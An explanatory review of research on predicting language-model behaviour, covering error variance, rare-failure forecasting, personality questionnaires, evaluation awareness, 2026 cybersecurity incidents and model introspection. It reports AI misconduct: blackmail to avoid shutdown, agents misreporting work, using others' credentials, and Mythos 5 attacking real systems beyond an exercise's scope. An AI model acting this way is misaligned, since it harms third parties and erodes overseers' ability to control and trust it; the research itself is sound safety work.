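Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on LessWrong, objects that sorting questions by how long models reason about them leaves other explanations open. Harder questions, for example, tend to take more reasoning. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question.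 The longer attempts were still much less consistent, though about as accurate. But a model may also reason for longer because it hasn't settled on an answer, so length could be a sign of inconsistency rather than its cause.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to reach it reliably.

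Variance is easier to reduce than bias if a user can run a task several times. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over E attempts, variance fell in proportion to 1/E and bias stayed the same. An agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, another LessWrong post, points out that a model with almost no error can score as highly incoherent, as in the last row of the table, and that a rock would score as perfectly coherent. The post also objects that the paper largely assumes models don't deceive on purpose. The last row illustrates that problem too, since a model that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred would get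 the same 99%. Replying under the post, apparently one of the paper's authors agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

A model can also be consistently wrong without having a wrong goal. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it has a high bias, but it probably just has its chemistry wrong. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear answers because bias is undefined without a target, and they say that bias could come to account for most of the error where developers reward the wrong thing. Reward-seeking would matter most in those cases, so their results are poor evidence against it. They are better evidence that forecasters should expect outcomes to vary more on long tasks than on short ones, and should not infer a motive from a single strange failure.

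### A case where the accounts disagree

Suppose a company has an agent read 300 letters overnight and report how many it read in full. The agent can skip letters and still report 300. The company runs the job many times in four versions. The letters are either dull or entertaining, but equally long. The agent learns either that a program will compare its report with a log of what it read, or that the program will check only that the report contains the number 300. The table shows, with invented numbers, the kind of pattern each account predicts for the share of wrong reports.

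| Account | Dull, log checked | Dull, only number checked | Entertaining, log checked | Entertaining, only number checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Reward-seeking | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Honest character | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Inconsistency | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A model with the preferences that Wang and colleagues found would skip more of the dull letters and avoid giving the company the unwelcome news. The log wouldn't change its behavior unless it also cared about its score. A reward-seeker would respond to the log and largely ignore how dull the letters were. An honest assistant, of the kind the persona selection model describes, would read the letters or admit that it hadn't.

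The last two rows are both flat, so the company would need to look at the errors themselves to tell the two explanations apart. Noise should produce some reports that are too low and some that are too high, and more errors with 3,000 letters than with 300. To test for a character, the company could start the job with a transcript in which the assistant has already cut corners. Wrong reports should then become much more common if the model bases its behavior on the character in the text.

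The real rates could also combine these patterns. If they were 5%, 60%, 5% and 20%, the agent would be cutting corners mainly on dull work that nobody checks, and a forecaster would need to know both its preferences and its beliefs about the grader to predict that. She would also have to be sure that the agent believed what the company told it. A reward-seeker that suspected a test might assume that someone was reading the log in every version. It would then report accurately in all four, and its results would look just like those of an honest character.

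## Predicting behaviour from tests and questionnaires

The company with the 300 letters could run the job many times, count the false reports and expect about the same rate next month, even if it didn't know why its agent cuts corners. Most practical forecasting of language models' behaviour works this way. A tester samples some situations, measures how often a behaviour occurs in them, and infers how often it will occur elsewhere. She needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders can do this too. But she has to assume that the model will behave in later situations much as it did in the ones she tested.

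### Who tests models, and what counts as success

Researchers in machine psychology test models with questionnaires and experiments adapted from the study of people. The method succeeds if a model's score stays stable when researchers repeat the questionnaire and predicts what the model does in a separate task.

In automated auditing, one AI system looks for situations in which another misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter a task, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught some models using other people's credentials to finish a job, and others inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because an auditor searches for misbehaviour and needs only one case to succeed, its findings don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. OpenAI therefore builds fixed tests from these findings to compare models.

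Government and independent evaluators check models that other organisations have built. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a non-profit. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that one purpose of oversight is to find concerning propensities before a model is released, so an evaluator succeeds if it gives a warning in time.

Confusion arises when people read a demonstration of what a model can do as a forecast of what it will do. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude Opus 4 learned from a fictional user's emails that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off milder options one at a time, which many headlines left out. An AISI report that July criticised many such tests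 for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The month before, the experiment's lead author had said he wanted a shocking demonstration to teach people what the risks look like. That is a fair defence of a demonstration, but a forecaster also needs to know how often the model makes threats when the emails contain no plan to shut it down.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the tester can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.3%, a million conversations would contain about 3,000 failures.

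If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a failure rate above one per million conversations, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure.

This calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. AISI used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If a monitor detects only half of all failures, the limit after 1,000 trials with no detected failures doubles to 0.6%. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations have the same mix as conversations in real use.

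### Extrapolating from near misses

Two queries can both get safe answers in a test even if one would get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour, and estimate it by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

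They then look at how this probability grows among the worst queries. The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in roughly a straight line, aψ + b, where a is negative. Only one query in n scores above the level ψ(n), so log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b. Rearranging this, and then turning the score back into a probability, gives

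ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and then put in a larger n. Under the formula, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor. In the invented example below, the factor is three quarters, so the exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, then 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5.

| Number of queries | Chance of failure on roughly the worst query | |
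|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

A failure can be likely overall even when each query is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. A tester who asked only the first 1,000 queries, once each, would almost certainly see no failures.

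Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the average miss was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

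They also tested something closer to a disposition. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need forecasts for questions where no prompt in the test made the bad answer more likely than not, and on those the errors were 14 and 18 points. The method had a much bigger advantage in forecasting how common such prompts would be. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 11, and the bell curve's by a factor of more than 10,000.

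These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and that users put models to new uses. They suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release, so they can update the forecasts as queries change.

### Personality questionnaires

A questionnaire would take far less work than thousands of trials. Psychologists commonly describe human personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In 2025, Serapio-García and colleagues published a framework in *Nature Machine Intelligence* for measuring these traits in language models. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), they gave two standard human questionnaires to 18 models and used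 persona prompts to shape the results. Such studies have found that each model gives broadly the same profile every time it is tested, and that profiles differ recognisably between models.

A stable questionnaire profile helps predict a model's behaviour only if the model behaves in line with it. *The Personality Illusion* compared the questionnaire answers of 12 post-trained models with their behaviour in tasks borrowed from psychology. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers record whether it changes its answer to agree. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in humans, compared with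 the 50% expected by chance.

Telling a model to be agreeable had a large effect on its self-reported agreeableness, but almost none on how often it gave way to the user. A company that writes a personality into a system prompt and checks it with a questionnaire could easily overestimate how much the prompt changed the model's behaviour.

One possible explanation is that human traits are the wrong categories for language models. Contreras tested this by writing 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five stable groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

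The average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, and its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded.

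Contreras also had three language models rate the replies. On responsiveness, which is close to general helpfulness, the tested models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who relied on AI judges alone would therefore have thought that this part of the questionnaire predicted behaviour.

Another possible explanation is that the questions are too general. Broad traits don't predict specific acts well in people either, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. What people say they intend to do in a particular situation is a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a NeurIPS paper by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), applied this idea to 11 models. It asked whether each model intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it saw itself as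 cautious.

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. Scores on the Big Five personality traits barely predicted it.

| Task, in the same conversation | Correlation, specific questions | Correlation, best Big Five trait |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | about 0.06 |
| Giving way to a user's opinion | 0.47 | about 0.06 |
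| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | about 0.06 |

The fourth task measured implicit bias and had a correlation of −0.59. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this from research on people who try to suppress a bias, and they leave the task out of their headline average of 0.40. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. Results varied widely between models. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a forecaster who took Sonnet's self-reports at face value would have done worse than one who ignored them.

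A model that has just written that it will be careful can read that statement when it plays the card game in the same conversation, so the questionnaire may influence the behaviour it is meant to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues found signs of this, as models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. When they put the questions and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how a developer would use a questionnaire, the answers lost most of their predictive power. They still predicted implicit bias and partly predicted honesty, but they did not predict whether models gave way to users. Persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make the behaviour match them.

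The questionnaires worked across conversations only where the behaviour stayed much the same in each one. In those cases, a tester could probably do as well by running the task once and assuming the model will do the same again. A questionnaire would be more useful for behaviour that changes with context, but the questionnaires failed there.

The two 2026 studies also asked different questions. Contreras tested whether self-reports show which of 25 models are more guarded or more verbose. Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether, within each model, behaviour changes in line with self-reports when the settings and prompts change. A customer choosing between models needs to know how they differ, and the evidence on whether self-reports show this is discouraging. Neither study used the separate method of asking models to predict how often they would show a behaviour.

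### When a model suspects a test

Testing a model's behaviour directly avoids the problems of self-report, but testers can still draw the wrong conclusions if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. A model's recognition that it may be in a test, whether stated or not, is called evaluation awareness, and it is now very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

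Considering the possibility is not the same as believing it, and the 96% doesn't show that the model acted differently as a result. But the effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester measures

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 20% ≈ 1.8%

If the same model suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations, its rate there is about 18%. The tester could try to correct for this by separating the runs in which the model mentions a test from those in which it doesn't. That would miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down, which researchers try to detect from its activations. The two groups may also differ in other ways, because a model is more likely to mention a test when the situation looks contrived.

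In one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is for helps explain the difference. For example, a model might try to get round a warning if it takes the warning to be an obstacle in a puzzle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests helped identify which models were safer even though they gave the wrong rates.

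One way to make tests more realistic is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. When the test involves an agent, a second language model has to imitate the responses of the agent's software tools, and a capable model may notice inconsistencies in those responses. Test designers therefore have to keep improving the imitation as models get better at detecting it.

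### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Evaluation awareness can also be mistaken. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving four Claude models and seven runs, in which models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise asked a model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and later got into a security company's live database.

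In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The model was evidently able to recognise the real internet, but during the incident it clearly described incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It nearly always wrote that it was in a simulation or didn't address the question.

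Anthropic then replayed the transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. A forecast based on its stated beliefs would have predicted a sharp fall in such actions. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never took its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

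The model's own recent activity also mattered. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in the context, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own work followed it. Tests in short conversations may therefore overstate how often an agent will obey during a long job.

Another of the four, an internal research model, broke off its attack once it realised that its target was real. But it carried on in most replays, so the good outcome was partly luck and is less reassuring about the model's character than it first appears.

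AISI had its own incident in July, in an exercise where it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs, of which only six were part of those incidents. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including even one of the six. The exercises and models differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they show how little an average over many situations can reveal about the few where a model behaves badly.

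*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the AISI incident in simulated replications. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the model mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse.

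The newspaper also reports that AISI edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of Anthropic's one added line. The position of the text might explain the difference, because Anthropic put its line right before the model's next action, but the two exercises also differed in other ways.

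Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both real and simulated and had no solution within its scope. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it easily reproduced the problem. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar contrast from Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

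According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Counting how often the models mention a test wouldn't settle this, since a model that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, or attack freely because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do on a real network.

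Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. The incidents support this advice, since Mythos 5's reasoning also referred to a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

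## Whether a model can say what it would do

The easiest way to predict what a model will do is to ask it. Personality questionnaires cover general traits, but a tester can also describe a situation and ask the model how often it would act in a certain way. Blandfort and Pawar did this with PropensityBench, a test in which an agent under growing pressure can finish its job with a safe tool or with a forbidden one that works equally well. All twelve model versions they tested (some were the same model with reasoning on or off) predicted that they would essentially never use the forbidden tool. This prediction held in every test condition for three versions, including both versions of GPT-5.5. The other nine used the forbidden tool about 42% of the time on average.

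GPT-5.5's answer was accurate, but the tester could learn nothing about GPT-5.5 from it, because models that did use the tool gave the same answer. A model can also say something accurate about itself in particular without drawing on any access to its own states. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, and they count this as a minimal case of introspection. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting, and that a different model can infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and sentence.

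A tester can show that a model's statement about itself is accurate by comparing it with measured behaviour. To show that the statement is specific to this model, she has to check that it describes this model better than it describes others, or better than the model's general statements about AI systems do. She needs stronger evidence to show that the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own states that outsiders lack. She can compare the model with an outsider who has the same evidence, or change an internal state and see whether the model's report changes too.

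### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison with an outsider. They gave a model a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence, and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter. At first, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt.

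Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Extra training examples didn't close the gap. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. After this training, its predictions about itself matched its new answers more often (35.4%) than its old ones (21.7%).

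Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would add to "Near the summits of Mount" could internally work out "Fuji" and then give the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, such as whether they would switch answers when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. Sycophancy is much closer to what a forecaster wants to know than the second letter of a word is.

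*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model might predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ. GPT-4o has to learn Llama's tendencies from examples, whereas Llama already has them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation would be privileged access but deny that it would be introspection in the stronger sense, which requires a model to represent something about its own states.

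Later comparisons have produced conflicting results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, though performance didn't carry over simply between models or tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to judge claims about how they would answer altered prompts. Training greatly improved their judgments, but each model learned to judge claims about the other as accurately as the other judged claims about itself.

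### Describing what training has changed

Models can sometimes describe a new tendency without being trained to predict their own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on particular behaviours, such as writing insecure code. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* recounts that the models could then state the behaviour explicitly, in sentences such as "The code I write is insecure".

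In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 in a way that causes emergent misalignment, then trained it again to reverse the effect. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions. A general idea of how AI assistants behave can't explain why the ratings changed with the model's own training, so the ratings were about the model itself.

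The model's self-ratings are weaker evidence of privileged access. If the persona selection model is right, training that makes the Assistant more malicious should also make it talk about itself as a malicious character would. An outsider who read the training data might have guessed the same ratings. Someone who can't see that data could still learn something by asking the model, at least when training has changed it as much as it did here.

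### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed models' internal states directly. For each of 50 words, he recorded a Claude model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracted the model's average activations for other words to get a direction. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its activations, added one of the directions to them, and asked whether it noticed anything.

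A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and then identified the thought correctly. This order was required because the injection could make the model write the word, and the model could then infer the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreeing can't explain the result. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", the model denied detecting any thought but still wrote that the ocean remained calm.

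Singh and colleagues argue that a model might only be noticing that something is unusual. They tested open-weight models in a condition where they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. This doesn't settle what Claude was doing, because outsiders could not run the version Lindsey had tested. Training might teach models to do better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuned models detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of concepts that were new to them.

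Detecting an injection may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which one. Early in pretraining, a simple probe could find the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Even before pretraining, when the model's weights were still random, the probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time. An injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and a model that can report it may be unable to inspect anything else, such as its reasons for a decision.

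A model that can report an injected concept, which is present in its activations when it answers, may still be unable to report its dispositions, which concern situations that may never have occurred.

### Explanations that help an observer

Users more often ask a model why it gave an answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the reply helps an observer predict what the model will say next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its judgement. A second language model then has to predict the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is

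gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of error that explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, so the gain is 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, each model's gain was between 11% and 37%. The average gain over the models was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

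*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests of explanations that rely on single outputs. Mayne and colleagues used single outputs, but they also ran two of the models repeatedly to measure the effect of randomness. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have scored a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

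Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than make it swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

An explanation could be helpful without being specific to the model that gave it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. In all five families, the replacements provided roughly nine tenths of the original gain.

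Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder, which is small but statistically clear in every family, to privileged self-knowledge. But the remainder may have a simpler cause. A model that gives cholesterol a lot of weight will rely on it in a diagnosis and also mention it in an explanation, without observing its own reasoning. Another model's explanation would reflect the weight that other model gives cholesterol. The first model's explanation would then be more informative about its own behavior, but only because the same weighting produced both the diagnosis and the explanation.

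### Twelve models describe themselves

*Strangers to Themselves* is the broadest test of whether models can forecast their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations:

- answering knowledge questions
- abandoning a correct answer under pushback
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points
- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- using forbidden tools under pressure
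- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's policy for an insistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- blackmail and similar acts by an agent whose goals are under threat.

The twelve entries were six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Each frontier model counted as two entries, one with reasoning and one without.

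Each evaluation tests a behavior under several conditions, such as the school subject in which the user pushes back. The basic question describes a condition and asks in how many of 100 such situations the model would show the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the answers with the measured rates across conditions, then averaged the correlations over models and evaluations. They chose their prompts on one part of the data and scored the answers once on the rest.

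| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test items and asked about itself | +0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact items and asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, shown the exact items and asked about themselves | +0.35 |
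| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Seeing the items improved the model's answers, but asking about the model itself rather than AI agents in general did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is well within the margin of error. Other models' answers did better still, though some of that lead probably comes from averaging, which cancels out individual mistakes. In a fairer comparison, which takes one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at +0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

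Seeing its own record didn't give a model an advantage over an outside analyst either. A model that was shown its measured rates in some conditions scored +0.19 when predicting its rates in the others. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outside analyst with the same record, scored +0.28.

A model's predictions about itself could score below the +0.53 and still contain information about the model that the average of other models misses, so Blandfort and Pawar measured what each method adds once the average is taken into account. Plain self-report added nothing detectable. Predictions from the exact items added a little (a partial correlation of +0.12), which might reflect self-knowledge or skill at reading the questions. A forecaster who already has measurements of similar models therefore gains little by asking the model about itself.

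### How much there was to know

A model can't reveal much about itself where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of behaviour that is specific to a model as

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the average accounts for about 44% of the reliable variation, and the other 56% is specific to the model.

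The estimated share was about 4% for knowledge questions, 10% for reward hacking, 76% for demographic bias and 97% for breaking airline policy. On knowledge questions, models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a model with perfect knowledge of its own strengths would give nearly the same forecast as one that knew only about AI in general. This makes a null result almost inevitable. Models differ a lot on demographic bias, so self-knowledge could have improved the forecasts. When the exact items were shown, asking about the model and asking about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

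That is probably the most informative null result in the study. The airline evaluation has a larger specific share, but it had only seven test conditions, and the model saw only the opening of a possibly long conversation. The model may have failed because the rest was hard to foresee. The shares are also upper limits, since a model may have stable quirks that it could never report.

### Flattery and fine-tuning

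Models gave different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On knowledge questions, where a high rate is flattering, they put their own rate higher. Models seem to answer "Would you?" with a statement of policy ("I would not") and a question about agents in general with an estimate.

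Asking models about AI agents in general isn't always more accurate than asking them about themselves. For reward hacking, models' answers based on a description were about 2 points too low when the question was about themselves and 31 points too high when it was about AI agents. Frontier models weren't clearly better than smaller ones at saying what they would do, although the margin of error allows for a modest advantage.

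Blandfort and Pawar then tried to train self-knowledge into four models. The kind of training used in *Looking Inward* raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but hardly improved its plain self-reports across situations (from +0.18 to +0.19). Training on measured rates worked better for the tendency it targeted, a leaning towards answering "yes". It raised the score for Llama's predictions of that leaning from +0.46 to +0.93 on new categories of question. But it also changed the leaning itself, so the researchers had to measure the leaning again to score the predictions. The gains also didn't carry over broadly to the nine evaluations.

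### Where the results conflict

Most of the positive results concern something the model is computing at the time. When Llama predicts the second letter of its answer, for example, the answer may already be in its activations. But the rate at which it gives way to pushback on history questions is a property of many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single computation contains it. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits their training results and the failures on long answers in *Looking Inward*. It also explains how a model could notice an injected concept and still be unable to say how often it lies.

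The work on explanations conflicts with *Strangers to Themselves* less than the titles suggest. Both found that most of the useful information was generic. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, but their observers predicted the model's answer after seeing its answer to a very similar question. Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts across a much wider range of situations.

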